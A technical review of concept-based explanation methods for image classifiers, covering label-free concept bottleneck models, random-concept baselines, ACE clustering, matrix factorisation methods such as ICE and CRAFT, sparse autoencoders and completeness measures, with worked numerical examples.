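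Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned trained networks into CBMs without concept labels for the training images. They kept the network fixed, computed how far its activations lie along each concept's vector, and trained a sparse linear classifier on the results. The vectors can be CAVs fitted to Broden images or, if the network is CLIP's own image encoder, CLIP's vectors for phrases. The phrases came from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers". On CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes, 170 Broden concepts gave 52.0% accuracy and 527 phrases gave 60.0%. The original model reached 70.1%. Adding a direct connection from the activations to the label raised accuracy to 69.1%, but this connection bypasses the named concepts.

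Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, had the language model GPT-3 write the concept list and made the method work with any network. They asked GPT-3 for the features most important for recognising each class, the things usually seen around it, and its broader categories. Filters then removed phrases over 30 characters, near-copies of class names, near-duplicates, and concepts with low CLIP scores on the training images. For each remaining concept, they trained a neuron to match CLIP's scores across the training images, and dropped it if the match was poor. The label predictor is a linear classifier with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

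| Task | Concepts | Ordinary network | Label-Free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.8% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1% | 65.1% |
| Birds | 211 | 76.7% | 74.3% |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 48.6% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1% | 72.0% |

ImageNet had been out of reach for earlier CBMs, since nobody was going to label over a million images with thousands of concepts.

In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) introduced LaBo, a method that splits 500 GPT-3 sentences per class into short concepts and keeps a varied set in which CLIP associates each concept with only a few classes. CLIP's scores for these concepts are the inputs to a linear classifier, whose weights start from GPT-3's pairing of concepts with classes. Averaged over 11 datasets, LaBo was 63.4% accurate with one training image per class, compared with 51.7% for a linear classifier on CLIP's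 image vectors. With all the training data, LaBo was slightly less accurate than that classifier, at 85.7% compared with 87.4%. The language model's knowledge of what things look like therefore helps most when there are few training images.

### Do random words work as well?

*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced GPT-3's bird attributes with random strings of one to five English words. The random strings were as accurate as GPT-3's attributes with 512 entries and close with 256, but far behind with 64.

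CLIP's image vectors in this experiment have 512 entries, and 512 scores are enough to recover them. Suppose an image vector has only two entries, (3, 1), and two meaningless phrases have the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The image's scores are 2.6 and 1.8. A linear classifier on the scores can recover the original vector by computing 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 3 and 0.8 × 2.6 − 0.6 × 1.8 = 1, so it can do anything that a linear classifier on the image vector could do. Mahinpei and colleagues' test with random concepts showed the same kind of leakage.

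Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, prove that even fewer random concepts can be enough to reproduce a network's output exactly. If the network's activations lie in an *m*-dimensional subspace and its last step is linear, a label predictor needs only *m* random concepts to do this. Real activations fit these conditions only roughly.

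LaBo usually uses 50 concepts per class, or 10,000 for the bird dataset, so its accuracy with that many is almost no evidence of whether the concepts are good. Yan and colleagues searched GPT-3's attributes for a small useful set and reached 60.3% accuracy on the bird dataset with 32 attributes, while LaBo needed 200 concepts to reach 60.9%.

Limiting explanations to a few concepts makes the comparison with random words fairer. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* counts how many concepts, on average, account for 95% of the contributions to a class score, and compares models at the same count. With about five concepts, the Label-Free CBM reached 58.1% accuracy on the birds and 62.2% on ImageNet. The paper's own model, whose concepts come from the network's activations, reached 73.7% and 72.2%.

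The same paper tested VLG-CBM, a newer method in which an object detector looks for the language model's concepts in the training images. The original version looks for a concept only in images of the classes it was written for. With random words as concepts, this version nearly matched the ordinary network's accuracy using only one or two concepts per prediction, because a concept marked present only in crow pictures acts as a label for "crow". When the detector checked every concept in every image, accuracy dropped, and real concepts were only slightly better than random words even in short explanations. Some newer work, such as *Concept Flow Models* (2026), uses random phrases as a baseline.

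### Errors in the lists and the scores

Some generated concepts can't be seen in a picture. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) lists examples from bird models that had survived the filters. The Label-Free CBM had "a Mohs hardness of 10", a measure for minerals, and "loud, rasping voice", and VLG-CBM had "a trackpad or mouse". CLIP still gives every photograph a score for a rasping voice. The score probably reflects which birds people describe that way, so the concept stands in for the species while the explanation appears to describe something visible in the photograph.

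Visible concepts can also be scored wrongly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that CLIP is less reliable for specialist concepts such as the blue-whitish veil, a sign of melanoma, and used labelled medical images for those. On bird images, VLG-CBM predicted its own concepts with an average AUC of 62% when the detector checked all images, and 46% for the worst tenth of concepts. Either the detector's labels were poor or the network couldn't learn many of the concepts, and telling which would require correct labels.

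Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that consistent errors do more harm than frequent ones. If a scorer misses clouds at random, the mistakes can cancel out over many images and leave the learned direction nearly right. If it labels every image of sky as "clouds", the "clouds" neuron learns to detect sky. The model's outputs then match its labels perfectly, so more labels from the same scorer would not reveal the error. They also warn about concepts learned on one image collection and applied to another, as when Yuksekgonul and colleagues use Broden. They suggest training a classifier to tell the two collections apart as a warning sign, since the error can be larger when that is easy.

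### Which limits are gone?

Most of the cost of labelling is gone. In the 2026 bottleneck paper, having GPT-4.1 label up to 1,000 images for a concept cost about 14 cents. The dictionary is also no longer a closed list of about a thousand concepts, in the sense that it can now be extended by editing a text file. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) has a language model write about 26 concepts per class for CIFAR-100 and keeps about 17 per class after filtering, so a single task gets more concepts than Broden has.

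But a long list doesn't give every unit a believable label. Oikarinen and Weng set a minimum score for such a label, and even with 20,000 words, 30% of the units in one network and 22% in another scored below it.

The dictionary is also still limited to concepts that people can put into words and the scoring model has learned. Schut and colleagues found concepts in AlphaZero that had no names before then, so no language model would have listed them. Where CLIP or GPT-4.1 has learned a concept incorrectly, its errors become part of the explanation. An analyst can catch these errors by checking a sample of the scores against human labels, which takes far fewer labels than Broden did but requires someone who knows the concept.

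## How do ACE and matrix factorisation find concepts without labels?

Predefined dictionaries leave out concepts that nobody has named, but these concepts may still appear as recurring patterns in a network's activations. In concept discovery, researchers look for such patterns first and name them afterwards.

Ghorbani, Wexler, Zou and Kim (2019) turned this idea into a method called ACE in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. TCAV users have to supply the example pictures, but ACE automatically cuts them out of the class's own images.

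### Clustering pieces of images

ACE explains one class of a trained classifier at a time. Ghorbani and colleagues applied it to 100 ImageNet classes in the Inception V3 classifier, with 50 training images per class. A segmentation program divides each image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels. It does this three times, producing 15, 50 and 80 segments, because coarse segments tend to contain whole objects and fine ones tend to contain parts or textures. This gives 145 segments per image and 7,250 per class.

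ACE then resizes each segment to the network's input size, fills the empty area with grey, and records the activations in one late layer. Earlier research had found that the closer two images' late-layer activations are, the more similar the images tend to look to people. ACE therefore groups the segments by their activations with K-means, which assigns each segment to the nearest of 25 centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.

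Many segments are meaningless, so ACE keeps only the 40 closest to each cluster centre, or at most 1,000 of the 7,250. It also drops clusters that come from too few images. For police vans, a cluster of asphalt should stay because nearly every photograph contains asphalt, but a cluster of grass from a single photograph should be dropped. ACE then uses each remaining cluster as the concept images for a TCAV score, which ranks the clusters by their importance to the class.

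### Are the clusters coherent, meaningful and important?

Ghorbani and colleagues wanted the examples of a concept to resemble each other, to mean something to people, and to matter for the prediction. To test resemblance, they showed about 30 people six images at a time and asked which one didn't belong. People averaged 14.9 of 15 correct answers for ACE's concepts and 14.6 of 15 for hand-labelled concepts from Broden. Both scores are too close to perfect to show which kind of concept is more coherent. ACE also had an advantage because it had already thrown away segments that fitted their cluster badly.

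To test whether the concepts were meaningful, 30 people chose between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class. They picked the concept 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word, and on average 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". People can therefore see that a cluster has a theme but disagree about its name, which matters if explanations use that name.

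Ghorbani and colleagues tested the concepts' importance on 1,000 new images. They assigned each segment to its nearest concept, then added or removed concepts in order of their TCAV scores. The top five concepts alone recovered about 80% of the original accuracy. Removing those five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. They also tried random and reversed orders, to check whether removing any five concepts would reduce accuracy as much.

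They also placed examples of a class's four most important concepts at random on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class, and for more than half of the classes it got over 40% right. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. For example, the network classified patches of zebra skin as "zebra" without any animal shape.

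Some rankings were surprising. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48.

### Splitting activations into parts

A cluster can hold only one concept per segment, and many pieces of an image contain several. Matrix factorisation allows for this. Suppose a layer has three units, and an analyst records their activations for three pieces of police van photographs:

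- a crop of a wheel gives (2, 2, 0);
- a crop of the police logo gives (0, 0, 3);
- a crop with both gives (2, 2, 3).

These rows form a table *A*, with one row per piece and one column per unit. Factorisation approximates it by a product of two smaller tables,

*A* ≈ *U* *W*ᵀ

Each column of *W* is a concept, given as a direction in the layer. Each row of *U* records how much of every concept one piece contains. Here the concepts (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) reproduce the table exactly:

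| Piece | Activations | Amount of (1, 1, 0) | Amount of (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (2, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Logo | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| Wheel and logo | (2, 2, 3) | 2 | 3 |

K-means with two clusters groups the mixed crop with the logo crop, because its activations are closer to the logo crop's (a distance of 2.83) than to the wheel crop's (3). The centre of that cluster becomes (1, 1, 3), and nothing in the result indicates that the mixed crop contains a wheel. Three clusters would fit the crops exactly, but "wheel and logo" would count as a separate concept.

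Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) adds the condition that no entry of *U* or *W* is below zero. This suits layers whose activations are never negative, which are common in image classifiers. It also means that concepts can only add up. Without the condition, one concept could contribute a large activation and another could subtract most of it, which would make it hard to say what either stands for.

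A computer finds the two tables by minimising the sum of squared differences between *A* and *UW*ᵀ. It fixes *W* and solves for the best *U*, then fixes *U* and solves for the best *W*, and repeats. Each step has a well-defined best answer, but the procedure can settle on a solution that is only locally best, so the starting values matter. The analyst must choose the number of concepts beforehand.

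A perfect fit may not be the only one. If the analyst had only the mixed crops (2, 2, 3) and (2, 2, 1), those two rows could serve as concepts and would reproduce the table as exactly as (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The wheel crop and the logo crop determine the answer. This is a good reason to cut images into small pieces, some of which will then contain only one concept.

### Deep Feature Factorization

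In *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, published the year before ACE, Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) applied NMF to the activations of a trained classifier. As far as they knew, they were the first to do so. They treated each position in the activation maps as a piece, so a layer with 512 units and a 14 by 14 grid gives 196 rows of 512 values per image. Each column of *U* can be rearranged into one heat map per image, which shows where that concept occurs.

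Increasing the number of concepts picked out finer detail. For a set of photographs of a gymnast, one concept covered most of her body, two separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated her arms from her legs, and four added the beam. The method needed few images, in one case five. It also separated parts of the Taj Mahal, which was not one of the classes the network had learned.

To compare the result with human labels, Collins and colleagues factorised images of cows and horses into three concepts each. They looked at only five of about 140 images to decide which concept matched the head, the neck and torso, or the legs. The cow concepts had IoU scores close to those of a model trained on labelled parts (40.5% against 41.6% for heads), but the horse head concept scored much lower than the model (28.9% against 47.2%).

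Low overlap with the labels did not always mean a bad concept. In the motorbike pictures, two of the three concepts matched "wheel", but the heat maps showed that one covered the top of the wheel and the other the bottom. The dataset has no separate labels for these parts, so an analyst with a fixed dictionary would have recorded two wheel detectors.

### ICE and the rebuilt prediction

ACE discards most segments, and there is no way to tell how much of the network's behaviour is lost with them. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replaced ACE's clustering with a matrix factorisation that can be reversed. Their method, ICE, can rebuild the activations as *UW*ᵀ and pass them through the rest of the network. If the prediction stays the same, the concepts have kept the information needed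 for it. Zhang and colleagues call this fidelity.

Many classifiers have only linear steps after the last convolutional layer, so the class score splits exactly into a part from each concept and, on real data, a remainder that the concepts don't capture. If *w* holds the class's weights for the units, each concept's weight for the class is the matching entry of *W*ᵀ*w*. Suppose the weights for "police van" are (0.5, 0.1, −0.2). The wheel concept then has a weight of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and the logo concept −0.2. The mixed crop scores 2 × 0.6 + 3 × (−0.2) = 0.6, which matches the score computed directly from its three activations.

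Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variation as possible and allows negative entries. With 5 to 50 concepts per class, PCA had the best fidelity, NMF was close behind and clustering was worst.

People judged the concepts differently. In a study with 157 participants, each person saw an image with one concept highlighted and had to match that concept to one of five from the same class, each shown through example pictures. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

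| Classifier and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three settings, but its lead over clustering was significant only for Inception V3. Participants judged their own success poorly. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, they were as confident about PCA's concepts as about NMF's, but correctly matched only half as many of PCA's.

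### CRAFT

*CRAFT* keeps the factorisation but changes the steps before and after it. It starts from the images that the network assigned to a class, including misclassified ones, because it aims to explain the network rather than the labels. It then takes random rectangular crops and enlarges them. Modern classifiers often train on crops, whereas ACE's grey-padded segments look unlike anything in the training data. *CRAFT* averages the activations over all positions in each crop, then uses NMF to divide them into concepts.

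Some of the resulting concepts are hard to interpret. *CRAFT* attributes this to late layers, where the activations of images from one class become increasingly similar and distinct concepts blend together. It therefore applies the factorisation recursively, taking the 10% of crops where the unclear concept is strongest and factorising their activations in an earlier layer into sub-concepts.

Tests with people gave this step modest support. Participants looked for the odd one out among five crops from the same class. The 36 machine learning experts found it 70.2% of the time for concepts and 74.8% for sub-concepts, a difference that could be due to chance. For the 37 laypeople, the rates were 61.1% and 67.0%, a barely statistically significant difference. When asked whether a crop fitted better with a sub-concept or its parent concept, both groups chose the sub-concept about three times in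 four.

#### Importance by Sobol indices

To rank concepts, *CRAFT* replaces the TCAV score with Sobol indices, which come from the study of how uncertain inputs affect the output of a calculation. The program multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number *m* between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and records the output *Y*. It does this many times. The total Sobol index of concept *i* is

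*S*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | all the other *m*)] / Var(*Y*)

This is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when every other concept is held fixed.

For the mixed police van crop, the output is *Y* = 1.2*m*₁ − 0.6*m*₂. The two concepts contribute variance in proportion to 1.2² = 1.44 and 0.6² = 0.36, so the wheel gets an index of 0.8 and the logo 0.2. Squaring removes the sign, so the logo's index is positive even though the logo counts against the class. If two concepts matter only together, as in *Y* = *m*₁*m*₂, each gets an index of 4/7, and the indices sum to more than 1 because the interaction is counted in both.

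In a test on more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores. One likely reason is that the random multipliers can remove a concept altogether, which a gradient doesn't capture.

#### Do the concepts help people predict the network?

*CRAFT* also used an existing benchmark that measures how useful explanations are. People study images with a network's answers and explanations, then predict its answers on new images. The utility score is their accuracy divided by that of people who saw no explanations. The three tasks involved a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, a classifier of leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart, and a set of difficult errors on two kinds of fox.

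| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CRAFT* | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| *CRAFT*, concepts without heat maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best of six heat map methods | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

*CRAFT*'s explanations helped a lot on huskies and wolves, where people who saw them predicted about 95% of the network's answers, compared with 62% for people who saw none. On the leaves, the advantage over the best heat map is too small to mean much. On the foxes, people who saw concepts did worse than people who saw no explanation, at 52% against 60%, and no heat map helped either. Concepts seem to help most when a network follows a simple rule that people can spot from examples.

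*CRAFT* traces each concept back to the pixels it came from, and the table shows that this also improved the result on the first task by 0.15. In one example, a ResNet50 had classified an astronaut on the moon as a "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and trousers like those of people clearing snow. An analyst would be unlikely to include snow trousers in a list of concepts for shovels.

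### One problem under different constraints

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that clustering, PCA and NMF all look for tables *U* and *W* that make ‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖² as small as possible, and differ only in what the tables may contain. Mathematicians call this problem dictionary learning. The dictionary is the set of directions in *W*, which come without labels, unlike the concepts in Broden.

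The figures below are for the last layer of a ResNet50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes. The last column shows how much the concepts change when the method runs on different subsets of the images.

| Method | Constraint | Error in rebuilding *A* | Share of zeros in *U* | Change between subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means (ACE) | one 1 in each row of *U*, otherwise 0 | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
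| PCA | perpendicular directions in *W* | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF (ICE, *CRAFT*) | no negative entries in *U* or *W* | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

PCA is mathematically guaranteed to reconstruct the activations best, but every piece then contains some amount of every concept. It can also miss a concept that is always present. If all dog pictures show a head, the head contributes little variation, so PCA may not give it a direction. K-means gives the simplest description and the largest error. Fel and colleagues prefer NMF as a compromise, which is reasonable for explanations that people have to read, though the error measurements alone can't determine how much error is acceptable.

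Fel and colleagues also observed that scoring concepts is the same task as making a heat map, with concepts in place of pixels. Once the model's output is written as a function of the concept amounts in *U*, any formula for the importance of a pixel also works for a concept. TCAV's gradient and *CRAFT*'s Sobol indices are two such formulas, and they derived seven more. The choice of formula hardly matters when the concepts come from the layer just before a final linear layer, since each concept adds its amount times its weight to the output. They proved that, in this case, four of the formulas rank the concepts in the best possible order for removing them one by one.

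The same scores can be computed for single images, so the images in a class can be grouped by the concept that mattered most in each. For "lemon", that concept was the texture of the peel in 90% of the images. The model classified only 40% of images correctly in a group where the main concept was "pile of round, yellow objects". It mistook an orange for a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof for a lemon because of its wedge shape.

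### Sparse autoencoders

The 2023 framework has a further entry, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It learns a dictionary in the same sense, but it computes the amounts *U* with a small network. For one row of activations *a*,

*u* = σ(*aE* + *b*), and the rebuilt activations are *uW*ᵀ

The encoder weights *E* and constants *b* produce one number per concept, and σ sets most of them to zero. A plain SAE sets negative numbers to zero and is trained with a penalty on the size of the others. A TopK SAE keeps the *K* largest numbers, and a JumpReLU SAE sets everything below a threshold to zero.

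In the police van example, the encoder could use (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the wheel and (0, 0, 1) for the logo. For the mixed crop (2, 2, 3), the encoder then gives the amounts 2 and 3, from which the decoder rebuilds the crop exactly. A TopK SAE with *K* = 1 would keep only the 3 and rebuild (0, 0, 3), losing the wheel much as clustering did. With a larger *K*, the SAE can describe a piece by several concepts.

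SAEs usually have many more concepts than the layer has units. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used artificial test data in which each row of 768 activations combined about 60 directions from a dictionary of 3,072 to 12,288. *CRAFT* instead uses NMF to compress a class into a few concepts. An SAE can also cover all classes together, so its dictionary describes the layer rather than one class.

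The main practical advantage of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is scale. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, point out that K-means, PCA and NMF usually don't learn from small batches of data, whereas an SAE trains like any other network. Ordinary NMF also fails on layers with negative activations, which many recent models have. Fel and colleagues compared SAEs with versions of NMF that accept negative activations on four large vision models, and the SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately at the same sparsity.

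An SAE's encoder produces the amounts in one step instead of solving for the best ones. Choi and colleagues measured how much this loses on artificial data by keeping a trained SAE's dictionary and solving for the amounts separately for each input. With 3,072 directions, this raised the share of the variation that a plain SAE reproduced from 66% to 89%. Their method drops the encoder and solves for the amounts throughout training, much as *CRAFT* solves for the concepts in a new image once *W* is fixed.

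### Which methods are in use

SAEs are now the dominant method, especially for language models. Barez and colleagues date their use on models with billions of weights to 2024. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) call them a standard tool but stress that they are only one of many dictionary learning methods. Choi and colleagues (2026) compared six SAE variants on vision and language models.

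NMF is still used for image classifiers. *FACE* (2025) builds fidelity into the factorisation by penalising differences between the classifier's predictions from the rebuilt activations and its original predictions. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) keeps the non-negative amounts and ties the directions to language. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) follows *CRAFT* to extract concepts from image patches, then freezes them and trains a new classifier on them, which gives a bottleneck model without any concept labels. Clustering is now used mostly as a first step. Archetypal SAEs, for example, restrict each direction to a weighted average of data points and usually start from K-means centres.

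## Do the unsupervised methods escape the dictionary's limits?

Concept discovery avoids the most obvious limit of a predefined dictionary because it needs no labelled list. Ghorbani and colleagues designed ACE because nobody can list every concept worth testing, and people may pick the wrong ones. For example, few analysts would have thought to test whether a basketball classifier relies on jerseys. Discovered concepts also come from the network's own activations, so they can include patterns that have no name, which network dissection would at best record as unmatched units.

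But people still make several choices before and after the search, and each can limit what it finds.

### What the analyst still decides

Unsupervised discovery depends on the images the analyst chooses, much as network dissection depends on its probe dataset. ACE, for example, works from 50 photographs of one class, and a concept that isn't in them can't appear in its clusters.

In ACE, the analyst also chooses a program to cut the images into segments, and that program doesn't use the network. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) object in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* that the segments may therefore have little to do with the features the network uses. Suppose a network recognises birds partly by the edge between a dark wing and a bright sky. Segmentation tends to cut along such edges, so wing and sky would usually end up in different clusters. ACE also stretches every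 segment to the same size, which discards its scale and can distort its proportions. Methods that factorise the activations at each position, such as ICE, don't have this problem.

Someone also has to set the number of concepts, which ICE leaves to the user. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, asked for 70 concepts in a classifier of 50 animal species and kept 53 after removing near-duplicates. Vielhaben and colleagues instead add concepts until they cover a chosen share of the classifier's weights. This is easier to justify because the share refers to the network, but the user still has to choose it. The number affects what counts as a concept, so Collins and colleagues' gymnast was one concept, then two, then three as the number changed.

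Finally, the method fixes the form a concept can take. ACE, ICE and SAEs treat a concept as a single direction. NMF also rules out negative entries, so it can't represent a concept such as "the first unit is more active than the second". Vielhaben and colleagues allow a concept to be a subspace, meaning all the weighted combinations of several directions. They argue that subspaces are general enough just before a final linear step, because that step can only separate linear structures. In earlier layers, a network could use curved structures that none of these methods would find.

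### Several answers that fit equally well

Even after all these choices, the activations may not determine the concepts, as happened earlier when every police van crop contained both a wheel and a logo. Take two such crops, with the activations (2, 2, 3) and (1, 1, 3). Here are three of the ways to factorise them exactly without negative numbers:

| First concept | Second concept | Amounts in crop 1 | Amounts in crop 2 |
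|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| (2, 2, 3) | (1, 1, 3) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

The first row separates wheel from logo, the second mixes some logo into the wheel, and the third simply uses the two crops as concepts. There are infinitely many others. For any invertible matrix *M*,

*A* = *UW*ᵀ = (*UM*)(*M*⁻¹*W*ᵀ)

so every *M* that leaves both new tables free of negative entries gives another exact answer.

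The choice changes the explanation but not the crops' class scores, which are 0.6 and 0 in all three rows. With the class weights used earlier for "police van", (0.5, 0.1, −0.2), the two concepts in the first row have weights of 0.6 and −0.2, so an analyst would report that the logo counts against the class. The concepts in the third row have weights of 0.6 and 0, so neither counts against it.

A crop with only a wheel, (2, 2, 0), would rule out the second and third rows, because both would need a negative amount to rebuild it. If wheels and logos always appear together, no such crop exists. TCAV has the same problem with stripes and hooves. In both cases, someone has to suspect the mixture and find pictures that separate the two concepts.

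SAE training favours descriptions with few active concepts. In the example, it would select the third row, which needs one concept per crop while the others need two. But that row's "concepts" are two different mixtures of wheel and logo.

Checking whether a method finds the same concepts twice is useful, but it doesn't show that the concepts are right. In the comparison by Fel and colleagues, K-means produced the concepts that changed least between subsets of the images, but it would group the wheel-and-logo crop with the logos every time.

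That comparison didn't cover SAEs. SAE training starts from random weights, and for the reason the table shows, two runs on the same activations could produce different dictionaries with equally small errors. Anyone who wants to use SAE features as a vocabulary should train the SAE more than once and check which directions recur.

### How much do the concepts cover?

A list of important concepts may still leave out most of what determines the prediction. Yeh and colleagues point out that ten concepts could all have high TCAV scores and still be far from enough. They define the completeness of a set of concepts as

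completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − chance accuracy) / (network's accuracy − chance accuracy)

The first accuracy is based on how strongly each concept appears in each part of the input, with weak values set to zero. A small network learns to turn these values back into activations, which go through the unchanged later layers.

Completeness is a property of the whole set of concepts. Suppose a network answers "yes" when an odd number of ten independent concepts are present, and each is present half the time. Knowing whether each of nine concepts is present doesn't help predict the answer, so those nine have a completeness of 0. Adding the tenth raises it to 1.

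On a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, four discovered concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. If guessing is right half the time, the concepts alone give an accuracy of about 89%. Three of them are easy to describe from the most common words in their examples. One has "worst" and "awful", another "not", "too" and "doesn't", and a third "excellent" and "wonderful". The most common words for the fourth are "movies", "like" and "see", and Yeh and colleagues suggest that it covers remarks about the plot without direct praise or criticism.

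They also added five examples of one concept at a time to the end of every test review. The average prediction (0 is negative, 1 is positive) was 0.516 without the examples. It fell to 0.103 and 0.364 with the two negative concepts, and rose to 0.594 with the plot concept and 0.678 with the praise concept. So the examples influence the network, including those of the concept that is hard to name. The plot examples could do this through a few friendly words, such as "love" and "good", which are also common in them.

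High completeness doesn't show that the concepts reproduce the network's answers, because Yeh and colleagues score accuracy against the true labels. Kůr and colleagues measure agreement with the network's own outputs. The two measures can differ a lot, since two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of inputs.

The other is whether the concepts mean anything. Schmalwasser and colleagues' proof that enough random directions can reproduce a network's output applies here too. Yeh and colleagues suggest that if completeness is very high but people can't make sense of the concepts, the network may rely on concepts that are hard to explain. The concepts may instead be arbitrary mixtures of ones that people would understand, like the second row of the police van table.

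#### Completeness from the classifier's weights

Vielhaben and colleagues calculate completeness from the network's weights and use no labels. If *w* holds the weights of one class in the final linear step, and *w*⊥ is the part of *w* perpendicular to all the concepts, then

completeness = 1 − |*w*⊥|² / |*w*|²

For "police van", |*w*|² is 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.30. The concepts (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) leave out the part (0.2, −0.2, 0), whose squared length is 0.08, so their completeness is 1 − 0.08/0.30 ≈ 0.73. Yet they rebuild both crops and their class scores exactly, because the first two units are equally active in both crops. The missing part of *w* would affect the score only for a picture in which those units differ. The weight-based measure therefore includes what the network could respond to, while reconstruction error depends on the pictures tested.

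On ten ImageNet classes in a ResNet50, Vielhaben and colleagues needed an average of 4.8 subspace concepts to reach a completeness of 0.5, compared with 146.7 PCA directions. There are fewer concepts because each one bundles about 44 directions, and together they use roughly 210, more than PCA. For a police van, the researchers tentatively named the five concepts "windows or livery", "livery", "blue lights", "building" and "tyres". A reader can tell little from a name like "livery" about which of the concept's many directions count for the class. At a completeness of 0.5, the concepts together also leave out half of the squared length of the weights.

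Coverage also depends on how the network was trained. For the class "beach wagon", five concepts reached a coverage of 0.89 in a ResNet50 trained with the original procedure and 0.49 in one trained with a newer procedure. Averaged over the ten classes, 30 concepts covered less in the newer network than three did in the older one. An analyst who can explain one version of a network almost completely with a handful of concepts may not be able to do so for a differently trained version.

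#### What a small reconstruction error guarantees

Kůr and colleagues prove that a small reconstruction error guarantees a small loss of completeness, measured by how well the concepts can recover the network's outputs:

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ *L* × reconstruction error

The fidelity error is the typical difference between the original output and the output from the rebuilt activations. *L* is the most the output can change when the activations move by one unit of distance. For a single class score computed by a final linear step, *L* is the length of the weight vector, here √0.30 = 0.55. If the rebuilt activations are typically off by 0.1, the score is typically off by at most 0.055.

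Kůr and colleagues checked this on a ResNet-50 with five methods, including PCA, NMF and an SAE, and with 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The bound held every time. The fidelity error was only about a quarter of the bound when measured just before the final layer, and about a tenth at the convolutional output before it, partly because most reconstruction errors lay in directions that hardly affect the class scores.

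This is an advantage over a fixed list of concepts, which has no bound on what it misses. But the bound covers only the output, and Kůr and colleagues write that the meaning of the concepts needs a separate evaluation. All three rows of the police van table have a reconstruction error of zero, so the bound is the same for each.

### Should the search favour concepts that look interpretable?

Yeh and colleagues add a term to their search that rewards concepts for being very similar to their closest image pieces and for having different directions from one another. This makes the results easier to read. Vielhaben and colleagues leave out such terms, warning that they might make a model "appear more interpretable than it actually is".

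They don't measure the effect, but the argument is sound. If the search rewards tidy concepts, finding tidy concepts is weak evidence that the network is organised that way. The completeness requirement helps, since a tidy set that lost information would score badly. But several sets can be equally complete, and the extra term then favours the one people like best. Vielhaben and colleagues accept that their choice may produce concepts that confuse non-experts, because networks probably don't rely only on human-like features.

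Concept bottleneck models differ because their training forces the network itself to use the listed concepts, so the list constrains the network as well as the explanation.

### Can people tell what the concepts are?

Yeh and colleagues tested recognition on artificial pictures with up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the labels. Twenty people looked at the ten closest examples of each discovered concept and picked the shape they had in common. With ACE, people agreed closely (4.6 of 5 matched the most common answer), but ACE's concepts recovered only 3.0 of the five relevant shapes. K-means on image patches recovered 3.75, PCA 3.9, and Yeh and colleagues' own method all five. Only eight people tested each method, but the ACE result shows that people can easily recognise a group and agree on a name for it even when the method has missed concepts that matter.

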